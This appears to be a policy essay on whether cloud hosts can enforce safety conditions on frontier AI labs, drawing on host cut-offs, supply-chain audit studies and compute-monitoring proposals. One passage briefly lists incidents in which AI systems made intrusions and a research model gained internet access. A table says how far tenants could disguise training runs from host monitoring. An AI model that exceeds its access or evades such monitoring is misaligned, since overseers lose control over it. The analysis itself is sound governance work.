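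In May 2025 Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the ban to new laws and pressure from payment processors, and does not mention a cloud host. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

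### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store huge numbers of intercepted phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a review nine days later. On 25 September it disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that Israel's defence ministry had bought for the unit.

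In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He also explained how the company had checked the allegations, which hosts rarely do. Microsoft searched its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, but did not open the ministry's files because it promises customers privacy. These records showed that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's account.

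Microsoft could therefore tell roughly how much its customer was storing and where, but it relied on journalists to learn what the data was. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". A host that rents raw computing power to an AI lab would have the same problem.

Microsoft had reasons to act besides its terms. Some of its employees had been protesting for months against its work for the Israeli military. *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, published by the Quaker campaign group AFSC, describes the decision as a reversal of the company's position a few months earlier. Smith said Microsoft had already insisted on the rule for more than two decades.

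Microsoft probably disabled the services too late to affect the archive, and there is no sign that the surveillance stopped. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes the Guardian's finding that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian, and the digital rights group EFF says that Amazon did not acknowledge its request for transparency either.

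Microsoft also kept most of the relationship. Smith said the decision would not affect the company's cybersecurity work for Israel. In a letter published in Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025), several human rights groups asked Microsoft to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military and government. Hosts may find it much easier to turn off a few services than to drop a whole customer, but losing only a few services is less of a threat to the customer.

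### Amazon and Parler

Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. It said it had 15 million accounts and preferred to remove as few posts as possible. On 9 January 2021, three days after Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend the network's hosting just before midnight the following day. Amazon said that Parler could not comply with its terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety".

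The companies disagreed about how much warning Parler had received. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), Amazon said it had repeatedly raised violent posts with Parler in the preceding weeks. Parler said Amazon first told it of a breach only hours before cutting it off, and that until then Amazon had seemed eager to do more business with it. Parler admitted that it had a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence.

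Parler sued and asked for an order restoring its service during the case. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January. The contract gave either company 30 days to fix a serious breach before the other could end the agreement. But the next clause let Amazon end the agreement immediately if it had the right to suspend service, and Amazon could suspend a customer for any breach. The contract also made Parler responsible for its users' posts, and Parler did not deny that some of them broke Amazon's rules.

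Parler also argued that the safety complaint was a pretext to help Twitter, which carried similar posts. Rothstein found almost no evidence for this. Amazon did not yet host Twitter's main service, so it could not have suspended that service, and an Amazon executive swore that the two companies had never discussed Parler. Rothstein accepted that Parler's injuries might be irreparable but did not decide whether they were. She noted that Parler had conceded that money could make up for much of the harm. She also rejected the idea that the public interest favoured making Amazon host violent content so soon after the riot.

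The judge did not dismiss Parler's claims, and she ruled before either side could demand the other's documents. Still, the ruling suggests that an AI lab whose contract had a similar clause could not count on a court to restore its service quickly. A lab would have a better case if it could deny the breach, which is easier when the rule is vague. If its host sold a competing model, it could also argue more strongly than Parler that the breach was a pretext, since Amazon had no social network to protect.

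Parler took longer than Civitai to recover. Eleven days after Amazon cut it off, it had only a bare-bones website on a Russian-owned service, according to *Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021). It came back in mid-February on the servers of SkySilk, a small American host. Parler tightened its moderation, but it made its biggest changes for Apple, which had removed its app the same weekend as Amazon's cut-off. Apple readmitted the app in May after Parler agreed to hide more posts on iPhones, though people could still see some of those posts on the website. Apple had offered to readmit Parler if it made specific changes, whereas Amazon lost its power over Parler once another host took the site.

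### Rule-breakers that hosts left running

"Nudify" sites use AI to turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes. The policy that Amazon applied to Parler banned content that was "obscene, abusive, invasive of privacy", which describes these images well. Yet many of the sites run on mainstream services.

Lakatos reviewed 85 nudify sites by hand in 2025 (*AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*). Based on the sites' source code, Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them (73 percent). Google's sign-in system worked on 53. Content delivery means storing copies of a site's pages close to its visitors so that they load quickly, so these counts do not show that the AI models ran on Amazon's machines. But losing this service would still make a site slower and easier to attack.

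The publicity did not shrink the business much. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) found that ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier. In his *Letter to Amazon re Nudify Apps* (April 2026), Senator Jon Ossoff asked the company how many nudify apps it had found on its services and how many it had acted against.

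A larger survey, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), identified 181 sites with a combined total of more than 40 million visitors a month. Cloudflare served 104 of the sites and Vercel, another web host, served 28. The institute saw no suggestion that these companies knew what the sites were doing. They may not have known about any particular site, but journalists had by then been publishing similar counts for months.

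Infrastructure companies also support sites that collect images. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) reports that researchers at Lancaster University and Dartmouth College checked 400 web addresses in early 2026 and found 88 sites with AI-generated sexual images of people who had not consented. Of these sites, 38 were dedicated to such images. The other 50 also had other material, so a host that cut them off would hurt users who had done nothing wrong.

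The researchers noted that the companies' terms often prohibit harmful content. Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google Serve Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026) reports that Google replied it could not investigate without the specific domains. Asking for the list was reasonable, but the researchers had found the sites with keyword searches and Google's own alerts, so Google could have looked for them too.

Enforcement would also have to be persistent. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found at least 12 groups of nudify sites, each with a single operator. An operator that loses one site can send its customers to another, and most use software that makes it quick to set up again elsewhere. The institute therefore recommends that providers coordinate. Some companies have managed to act, however. In March 2026 the institute's staff could easily find nudify apps in Apple's and Google's app stores, but by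 June the same searches no longer turned them up.

### What makes a host act

Hosts seem to respond more to publicity than to what they can see themselves. OctoML could see the most of any of these hosts, because it received every prompt and generated every image. It knew about the abuse but kept serving the customer until 404 Media published OctoML's messages. Microsoft could see much less and acted seven weeks after the Guardian's report. Amazon had complained to Parler for weeks, but cut it off only when the riot made Parler national news.

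This pattern is partly an illusion, because the public mostly hears about cases that journalists were already covering. When a host quietly suspends a customer, neither company has much reason to announce it, and hosts routinely suspend accounts for spam and fraud without any press attention. But this reporting bias doesn't easily explain OctoML's messages, which show that the host knew about a serious problem and chose to keep the customer.

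The chance of a cut-off, *p* in the earlier model, can be split into two parts. Let *e* be the chance that journalists expose a violation and *a* the chance that the host then cuts the customer off. Let *n* be the chance that the host notices an unexposed violation by itself, and *b* the chance that it acts on what it alone knows. Then

*p* = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *n* × *b*

If a host rarely acts on the violations it notices, closer monitoring does little to make cut-offs more likely. As a guess, suppose journalists expose one violation in ten and the host acts on half of those, while it notices half of the rest itself and acts on one in twenty of those. The chance that a violation leads to a cut-off is then about 7 percent. If the host noticed every violation, the chance would rise to only 9.5 percent. If journalists instead exposed twice as many, it would rise to 12 percent.

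How much revenue a host would lose also matters. Parler was a tiny part of Amazon's business, and Microsoft gave up only some of its sales to one ministry. Civitai was probably much more important to OctoML. Civitai applied its new child-safety measure to over 1.4 million images on the measure's first day, and that is a lot of business for a start-up to lose. This may be why OctoML hesitated when it first learned of the abuse.

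All three customers could move to other hosts. Civitai's software was fairly standard, and its computing needs were modest compared with a frontier lab's. Unit 8200 needed mostly storage. Parler had the hardest time, probably because several companies dropped it at once and few reputable hosts wanted it, but it was back online within five weeks. A customer that can find another host quickly has little reason to adopt the old host's norms, and none of the three is known to have done so because of the cut-off.

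### No known case involving a frontier lab

No host is publicly known to have cut off a frontier lab over safety. The only known public threat is Musk's statement that SpaceX could take back its machines from Anthropic if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The closest actual case is Microsoft's delay in selling Grok 4, but Microsoft never withdrew a service that xAI already used.

AI companies have cut each other off for commercial reasons. In August 2025 Anthropic stopped OpenAI from using Claude, Wired reported, because OpenAI's staff had allegedly broken a rule against using it to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for safety testing. OpenAI's own products kept running because Anthropic supplied it with a model rather than computing power.

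A frontier lab would find it much harder to change hosts than Parler did, so the threat of a cut-off should worry it more than it worried Civitai. But SpaceX relies heavily on Anthropic's rent, so it would lose far more by cutting Anthropic off than Amazon did by cutting off Parler. A host in that position would be more likely to copy Microsoft and disable one service, such as the machines used for a dangerous test, while the rest of the lab's work continued.

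Hosts have also had few occasions to act. Since late 2025 the public has learned of at least four serious incidents at labs that rent their machines: the Chinese state-sponsored attacks with Claude Code, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, the intrusions by Anthropic's systems, and the OpenAI research model that gained internet access in September 2026. No host is known to have suspended a lab over any of them. If hosts suspended a lab after one such incident in four, there would be a 32 percent chance of no suspensions in four incidents. The record so far makes routine suspensions unlikely, but it is weak evidence of what a host would do after an accident that killed people.

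## How standards spread through dependence in other industries

Hosts have rarely cut off AI companies, so there is little direct evidence of what their rules could achieve. Other industries have longer records. Researchers have measured whether exporters adopt their customers' standards, whether factories improve when a big brand inspects them, and whether iPhone apps obey Apple's privacy rules. In most of these studies, companies and governments adopted a rule on paper more readily than they changed their practices.

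### Exporters and ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is a voluntary standard for how a company manages its effects on the environment. It requires a company to set up and document a management system, train its staff, and have accredited outside auditors check the system regularly, but it sets no limits on pollution. A frontier safety framework is similar in that it mostly describes how a lab will make decisions.

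*Racing to the Bottom?* (Prakash and Potoski, 2006) followed 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged firms to adopt ISO 14001 if their country's main export markets had already adopted it. Large buyers are one likely reason. *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* (Berliner and Prakash) reports that General Motors, Ford and BMW require their overseas suppliers to be certified. A parts maker that gets certified to keep Ford's business has clearly inherited the standard from its customer, but we can't tell from national totals how many certificates came about this way.

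Later research mostly supports the finding. *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?* (Liston-Heyes and Heyes, 2019) combines 20 years of published studies. Liston-Heyes and Heyes found substantial publication bias toward positive results, but exporting still had an effect on adoption after they corrected for it.

Berliner and Prakash found, in data on 129 countries from 1997 to 2009, that pressure from trading partners and foreign investors led firms to get certified only where regulation was poor, which they judged by levels of corruption. They argue that a foreign buyer cannot see how a distant factory operates and assumes the worst if the local authorities take bribes, so a certificate helps a careful firm stand out. If the same is true of AI, a host's safety demands would matter most for labs in places with weak AI laws, and less in California or the EU as governments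 there begin to enforce theirs.

There is also some evidence that certified firms behave better. Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied nearly 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. They estimated that certification improved compliance with the law, even after allowing for the facilities' earlier records. The certified facilities may have been more committed to the standard than a supplier that joins only because a customer insists. In *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, Potoski and Prakash (2014) found that the standard's effect on pollution depended on how strict a country's own regulations were.

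### Labour laws and labour practices

*Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) provides the clearest comparison between standards in law and in practice. It covers workers' rights to form unions, bargain collectively and strike in 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. The researchers gave each country one score for its laws and another for actual practice, such as whether employers sacked union members. They based the scores on reports by the US State Department, the International Labour Organization and an international trade union body.

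The researchers then measured the standards of the countries that each exporter sold to:

exposure = sum of (each destination's score × its share of exports)

A one-point rise in exposure was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points in the exporter's own score for laws three years later. If a country moved a third of its exports from destinations that score 18 to destinations that score 27, its exposure would rise by three points and its own score for laws should rise by about 0.9 points. That is a fairly large change, since the standard deviation of the scores for laws was 2.3 points. The total amount a country traded made no clear difference.

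The effect on practices was less than half as large and appeared only after three years. It disappeared when the researchers controlled for colonial ties and membership of international organisations, or for changes that affected all countries in the same year. The effect on laws remained after both checks. It also remained when the researchers tested whether importers were simply choosing countries with better labour rights, by replacing actual trade with the trade expected from factors such as distance, wealth and shared language.

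Similarly, countries in trade agreements with enforceable human rights conditions tended to have stronger labour laws but no better practices. Where the conditions were unenforceable, practices were slightly worse a year later. Greenhill and colleagues suggest that governments with poor records may prefer to sign agreements that cannot bind them. An AI lab with poor safety practices might likewise be happy to accept a host's vague promise of "responsible AI".

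The gap partly reflects what an outsider can check. The political scientist David Vogel named the "California effect" after California's strict limits on car emissions, which spread to other states and then to Europe. A regulator can test a finished car, but has to visit the factory to learn how the company treats its workers. Similarly, a host can test a finished model in its marketplace, but can't learn from those tests how the lab trained it.

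### Inspecting factories for Nike and Hewlett-Packard

Nike has required its suppliers to follow a code of conduct since 1992. By the mid-2000s, it had 90 staff checking compliance. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) uses records that Nike shared from these checks, covering more than 800 factories in 51 countries.

Nike's two ways of measuring factory conditions gave conflicting results. One was a long audit, announced in advance, that gave each factory a score out of 100. The 117 factories that Nike audited at least twice averaged 64 the first time and 70 the second. The other was a grade from A to D, which local compliance managers based on everything they knew about a factory. Of the 763 factories with more than one grade, 42 percent stayed the same, 36 percent got worse and 22 percent improved.

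Compliance managers told the researchers that some suppliers were learning to pass the audit by preparing better documents and perhaps coaching workers. The managers knew the factories well enough not to be fooled. Nike was also becoming stricter in these years, which may have lowered some grades. Either way, a host that relied on a lab's written safety reports could easily see the reports improve while the lab's conduct stayed the same.

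Factories that sold a larger share of their output to Nike had lower audit scores, other things being equal. A factory that made everything for Nike scored about nine points lower than one that made almost nothing for it, or four to five points lower after allowing for region. Resource dependence theory predicts the opposite. Locke and colleagues suggest that factories with several customers may have improved because the brands were all asking for similar things. Anthropic, which has four large hosts, might likewise respond more to a demand from all four than to one from its largest host.

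Visits from Nike staff were associated with better scores, even when the researchers left out visits by compliance staff. Many of the other visitors were helping factories improve quality or schedule their work, which reduced the need for overtime. This supports the idea that norms spread through shared work, although Nike's engineers may also have preferred to work with factories that were already well run.

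Hewlett-Packard's records are a little more encouraging. *Production goes global, compliance stays local* (Distelhorst, Locke and colleagues, 2015) examines 484 audits of 261 supplier factories in 14 countries. HP's own staff did most of the audits, but their results were broadly similar to those of outside auditors at the 29 factories that both inspected. The table shows some of the changes at factories that HP audited more than once.

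| Standard | Factories complying at first audit | At last audit |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on substances in the product | 50% | 84% |
| Non-discrimination | 50% | 75% |
| Dormitories and canteens | 37% | 61% |
| Working hours | 22% | 30% |
| Wages and benefits | 57% | 57% |

Compliance improved clearly on 12 of 20 standards. It improved most on the substances used in the product, which a customer can test for. The EU banned several hazardous substances from electronics in 2006, during the audit period, so the law may explain much of that improvement. Factories made no progress on wages, which probably matter most to workers and can be expensive to raise.

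There was no comparison group of factories that HP left alone, so some of these improvements might have happened anyway. Distelhorst and colleagues found that the country a factory was in was the best predictor of compliance, far ahead of repeated audits, training and HP's power over the supplier. Compliance with industrial hygiene rules rose from 44 to 100 percent at Mexican factories but fell from 28 to 25 percent at Chinese ones. The researchers attribute such differences to local regulators who could impose penalties and to independent groups that spoke up for workers. Locke's later book, which draws on more than 120 factories and 700 interviews in 14 countries, recommends combining private rules with public regulation.

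Brands can also reward factories for meeting social standards. Distelhorst and Locke's *Does Compliance Pay?* covered more than 2,000 factories in 36 countries and found that reaching compliance was associated with an average increase of 4 percent in retailers' annual purchases. The increase was mostly in clothing, where campaigners had pressed brands for years. It may be enough to pay for new fire exits, but probably not for much higher wages.

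### Apple's tracking rules

Apple can build some of its rules into the phone, which a clothing brand can't do with a factory. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking a user. If the user refuses, the phone withholds its advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. Apple also makes developers publish a "privacy nutrition label" that lists the data their app collects.

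In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared 1,759 apps from the British App Store before and after these changes. The identifier rule stopped apps from getting the code from users who refused. But the apps contained about as many tracking libraries as before. These libraries are ready-made software that sends data to advertising and analytics companies. Many apps also still collected details about the phone that can help to identify it without the code, a practice known as fingerprinting. Apple bans fingerprinting, but the researchers found a few apps that got a shared identifier from an outside company's server, where Apple could not see how the company produced it.

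The labels, which Apple trusted developers to fill in truthfully, were even less reliable. About a fifth of the apps were labelled as collecting no data, yet roughly four in five of those contained a tracking library. An app can include such a library without using it, but about two-thirds of these apps contacted a known tracking company as soon as the researchers opened them. *Lalaine* (Yue Xiao and colleagues, 2023) compared the labels of 5,102 apps with their code and the data they sent, and also found that false labels were common.

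Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimated that Apple's rule would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Meta had little choice but to accept the rule, because the only real alternative to the iPhone was Android and Meta could not move its users there.

Apple also sells advertising, and its definition of tracking leaves out much of what a company does with data from its own services. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it introduced the permission system. The authority did not object to the aim of protecting privacy but found Apple's method neither necessary nor proportionate. A host with its own frontier model would face similar suspicions if its safety conditions were easiest for its own lab to meet.

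### Card companies and adult content

Card companies have forced quicker changes than any of the buyers in these studies, though the evidence comes from individual cases in 2025. Visa and Mastercard set rules for the banks and payment processors that handle a website's sales, and the banks and processors pass those rules on to the website.

Civitai, the image-generation site that lost its host OctoML in 2023, tightened its rules on extreme sexual content in April 2025 and banned models of real people in May, partly to keep its card payments. It still allowed other explicit images, which attracted many of its users. Its card processor stopped serving it later in May, and Civitai turned to cryptocurrency and other payment methods.

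Two video game stores gave in more fully that summer. An Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, had urged payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games about rape and incest. In July, Steam, the largest store for PC games, banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed hundreds of games. A week later the smaller store itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, including many lawful games that nobody had complained about. It later restored free games, but paid ones were harder to restore because it still needed a processor willing to handle the sales.

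Outsiders couldn't easily tell who had made the decision. Mastercard said that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve, which runs Steam, said that Mastercard had refused to deal with it directly, and that processors had cited a Mastercard rule against sales that "may damage the goodwill" of the company. Both accounts may be accurate. A cautious bank can read a vague rule more strictly than the card network that wrote it would, and a shop that can't question the network has to accept the bank's reading. Something similar could happen in AI hosting, because San Francisco Compute's terms let it suspend a customer to protect its contract with a supplier.

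These changes affected conduct as well as policy, since customers could no longer buy the games on Steam. But they were easy to make and check, because Valve could remove a game in minutes and anyone could look at the shop's pages. Banned material can also move elsewhere, as Civitai's models of real people did.

### Which comparison fits AI hosting

The table compares these relationships with the two main kinds of AI hosting. The company or country with less power is the dependent party.

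| Relationship | Alternatives for the dependent party | What the powerful party can see | Do they compete? | How clear the rule is | Who pays for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importers and exporters | usually many buyers | certificates and public reports | sometimes | clear for a certificate, less so for labour practices | the exporter may lose orders |
| Brands and factories | usually other brands | conditions on the day of an audit | rarely | detailed | the factory may lose orders; workers bear the harm |
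| Apple and app developers | Android | the app, but not the developer's servers | often | clear for the identifier, less so for fingerprinting | the developer may lose access to iPhones |
| Card companies and websites | very few | whatever the site shows the public | no | often vague | the site, and sometimes its bank |
| Host and lab, raw compute | a few large hosts, often with no spare chips | very little | usually | few public safety rules | depends on private contracts |
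| Host and lab, marketplace | other marketplaces and the lab's own service | the finished model, requests and customer accounts | usually | clear for customers, less so for labs | the lab may lose some sales |

Apple is the closest overall match to large AI hosts. Like most of them, it supplies something that developers can't easily replace, and it competes with some of those developers. Its experience suggests that a host can enforce the rules it builds into its own systems, but that its other rules mostly produce paperwork. Microsoft's sale of access to Grok fits this pattern. Microsoft put its own filter around the model, while xAI's own version showed little sign of change.

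The comparison fails because SpaceX relies heavily on Anthropic's rent. Apple can remove almost any app without a noticeable loss of income, and Steam's adult games were a tiny part of the card companies' business.

Apple is also a poor guide to raw compute rental, because it can inspect every app it distributes. The factory studies are more useful for rules about training and testing, because the host would have to read the lab's records, interview its staff and decide whether to believe them. A host might learn more from its own engineers who work with the lab, if the contract let them report what they saw.

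Even the factory comparison is imperfect, because a brand pays its suppliers while tenants pay their host. A brand can reward a careful factory with a slightly larger order, but a host would have to offer something else, such as a lower price or earlier access to new chips. Labs short of computing power might well value early access more than a clothing factory values 4 percent more orders.

The lease may also end before safety norms have time to spread. The effect on labour practices took three years to appear, but either side could end Anthropic's first SpaceX lease after about a year.

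## Whether hosts could and should impose safety conditions

Hewlett-Packard's suppliers improved most on a standard that HP could test in the finished product. A host imposing a safety condition on an AI lab would also do best with one it could check. Even then, it is debatable whether a company that rents computers to the lab, and often competes with it, should have that power.

### What a host can check

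In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) worked out what hosts can learn without reading their customers' data. They studied hosts' privacy policies and interviewed staff at six commercial hosts.

| Information | What it tells the host | Can the tenant disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | who is renting, and from where | often, for example with a shell company |
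| Billing records | the most computing the tenant could have done | hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | whether the work looks like training or like answering requests | partly, but the work would probably run slower |
| Activity on each chip, which only some hosts record | the same, in more detail | partly, again at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and test results | what the model is for and how the lab tested it | the host does not normally see these |

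Billing records are the most reliable of these. A host can estimate how much computing a tenant has done as follows:

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed used × time

In 2023 President Biden ordered labs to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of that size would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips 90 days. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 chips, so Anthropic could do that much computing there in under a month, even if none of them were faster than an H100. SpaceX could work out from its own records how much computing Anthropic had done, but not whether Anthropic had trained one huge model or twenty small ones, or had used the chips only to answer customers' questions.

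Power use and network traffic help narrow this down. During a big training run, thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data mostly with each other. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software used such patterns to distinguish ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy.

That accuracy is still too low to justify accusing anybody. Suppose a host runs 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are frontier training runs, and its software misjudges 5 percent of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the frontier runs and about 50 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Training has also become harder to recognise since 2024 because labs now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and much of that work looks like answering customers' questions. The model generates huge numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well.

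Heim and colleagues found no way for a host to confirm that a lab had run a particular safety test without seeing the lab's code or data. Confidential computing might eventually make this possible. A sealed part of the chip would run the test and produce a signed record of the result, while keeping everything else secret. As of 2024, nobody had fully proved this in commercial use. The record would also show only that the lab had run the test, not whether the test was hard enough.

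### Four roles for a host

With these limits in mind, Heim and colleagues propose that hosts take on four roles. As a securer, a host protects the buildings, hardware and networks that hold a lab's models. As a record keeper, it records who used its machines and how much, so that investigators can trace an accident. As a verifier, it checks who its customers are and whether their biggest jobs match what they said they would run. As an enforcer, it slows down, limits or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules.

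Hosts already do much of what enforcing safety conditions would require, for their own reasons. They keep detailed records for billing, and they can close any account. Their security is probably good enough to stop opportunistic thieves but not a government's hackers. They can probably verify a customer's identity and the size and broad type of a job.

Hosts can enforce safety conditions only crudely. Heim and colleagues judged that a host could not shut down one dangerous model without also stopping the customer's other work, unless it could see the customer's code or data. A host worried about one model would probably have to shut down harmless work too, which gives it another reason to hesitate before enforcing its conditions.

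Heim and colleagues mainly want hosts to help enforce public law, but they add that hosts could also write and enforce safety rules in their own terms of service.

### Know-your-customer checks

Know-your-customer rules require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a similar scheme for hosts.

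The government would set a threshold for the total amount of computing a customer uses. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Each host would add up each customer's chip hours, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Before a customer crossed the threshold, the host would verify the company's legal identity, directors and ultimate owners, and ask what the computing was for. The host would keep records and report any customer that fitted a high-risk profile, such as one with unexplained funding or a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need. The government could then order the host to pause or stop the service.

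This identity check would help to find unknown developers and companies barred from using American chips. The government would learn very little from it about Anthropic, which describes its largest compute deals in a public prospectus. Egan and Heim suggest that if a law made safe-development practices mandatory, hosts could later ask for confirmation that a customer follows them, which would turn the identity check into a safety condition.

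A customer might try to stay below the threshold by splitting its work among several hosts. Bank customers did the same when the US government made banks report cash transactions above $10,000. To catch a customer doing this, hosts would have to share information about their customers, which American antitrust law may restrict. The US competition authorities have said that companies may share information about cyber threats, and Egan and Heim want similar guidance for compute.

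The banking rules also did little until the government enforced them. Egan and Heim report that regulators and many banks ignored the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985. Then the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reporting rose sharply.

### The law in late 2026

California's *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have imposed know-your-customer duties on any AI host whose customer rented enough computing power to train a very large model. The host would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would also have had to repeat these checks each time the customer rented that much computing power, keep records of them for seven years, and be able to shut down all the machines the customer was using to train or run models.

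The bill required hosts to be able to shut a customer down but did not specify when they should do it. It assigned independent auditors, rather than hosts, to examine how the customer tested its models, and the developer would have had to hire an auditor every year from 2026.

The penalties for hosts were small. A first violation could cost a host up to $50,000, and a group of related violations up to $10 million. Amazon's contract with Anthropic guarantees Amazon an average of about $11 billion a year, so even the larger fine would have been less than 0.1% of one customer's annual payments. The bill also allowed court orders and claims for damages, which would have worried Amazon more.

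In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, said the rule would also let it restrict access for people who use American cloud services for cyberattacks. Hosts would have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with such attacks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and there is no sign that Commerce has finalized it since.

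Export controls leave a similar gap. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that they don't generally stop a data centre from renting out advanced chips over the internet to a customer in a country where it couldn't send the chips. The Remote Access Security Act would let the US Commerce Department require licences for such rentals. It passed the House 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In June, two House members introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let hosts voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)).

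Congress may soon act on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported in November that lawmakers might add three chip measures to the annual defence bill, including one that covers this use. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last senator whose approval they needed agreed on 3 December.

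| Measure | What it would mean for hosts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | identify large customers, keep records, be able to shut them down | vetoed in 2024 |
| Commerce's rule on cloud customers | identify foreign customers, report some large training runs | proposed in 2024, apparently never finished |
| Remote Access Security Act | may need licences to rent chips to some foreign customers | passed the House |
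| Cloud Security Act | may report suspected misuse | introduced in June 2026 |
| Chip measures in the defence bill | limits on remote access by Chinese firms | lawmakers have agreed to attach them; not yet law |

No American law in force seems to require a host to check how a lab tests its models, though hosts must obey sanctions and the terms of individual export licences. The bills before Congress are also about who uses the chips, and would do nothing about a careless American lab.

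Some conditions come from a host's own suppliers. Faisal reports that on 30 November Nvidia said specialist hosts outside the United States would have to adopt software that can track its chips for government audits. Three days later, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about smuggling. A private company can evidently impose a monitoring condition on hosts quickly when it is under government scrutiny.

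### When a court might blame the host

A host might also impose safety conditions to avoid being sued. The best-known test of this involved Google and Character.AI, a start-up whose chatbots play characters.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She said he had become deeply attached to one of Character.AI's chatbots. Character.AI's founders had developed chatbot technology at Google before they left to start the company. Google later supplied the company with cloud computing, and in August 2024 it paid to license Character.AI's technology and rehired the founders. Google argued that the two companies were separate and that it had not designed or run Character.AI's app.

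In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to continue, including claims against Google. Garcia had argued that Google was liable as the maker of a component of the product, and that it had knowingly helped Character.AI cause harm. At that stage Conway had to assume Garcia's allegations were true and decide only whether they could support a claim. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not publish the terms, and no court decided whether Google was responsible.

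A company that only rents out chips would have a much better defence. Garcia's case against Google relied on Google's technology and close ties to the founders, as well as its cloud service. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter, Google and Facebook had aided a terrorist attack by letting Islamic State use their services. It held that supplying a service to the general public, without knowingly taking part in the wrongdoing, was not enough for liability.

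This discourages hosts from inspecting a lab's safety work, because they may learn something that later counts against them. A host that tells the lab how to build its product may also look like one of the product's makers. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise a host to stay ignorant and to make the lab promise to cover any losses, as San Francisco Compute does with its customers.

But such a promise only helps if the lab can pay. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. After such an accident, victims would look for other companies with money, and Google or Amazon would be obvious targets. If lawmakers want hosts to check on labs, they should probably protect hosts that check honestly and act on what they find, because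 otherwise a host that doesn't check may face less legal risk.

### Few hosts, but several ways around them

The main argument for safety conditions is that frontier labs depend on very few hosts. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from five companies. A government could deal with five hosts more easily than with the millions of people who use powerful models.

In the earlier model, this power depends on chips staying scarce. It would also fade as labs arranged their own sites, which Anthropic has begun to do through Anthropic Direct.

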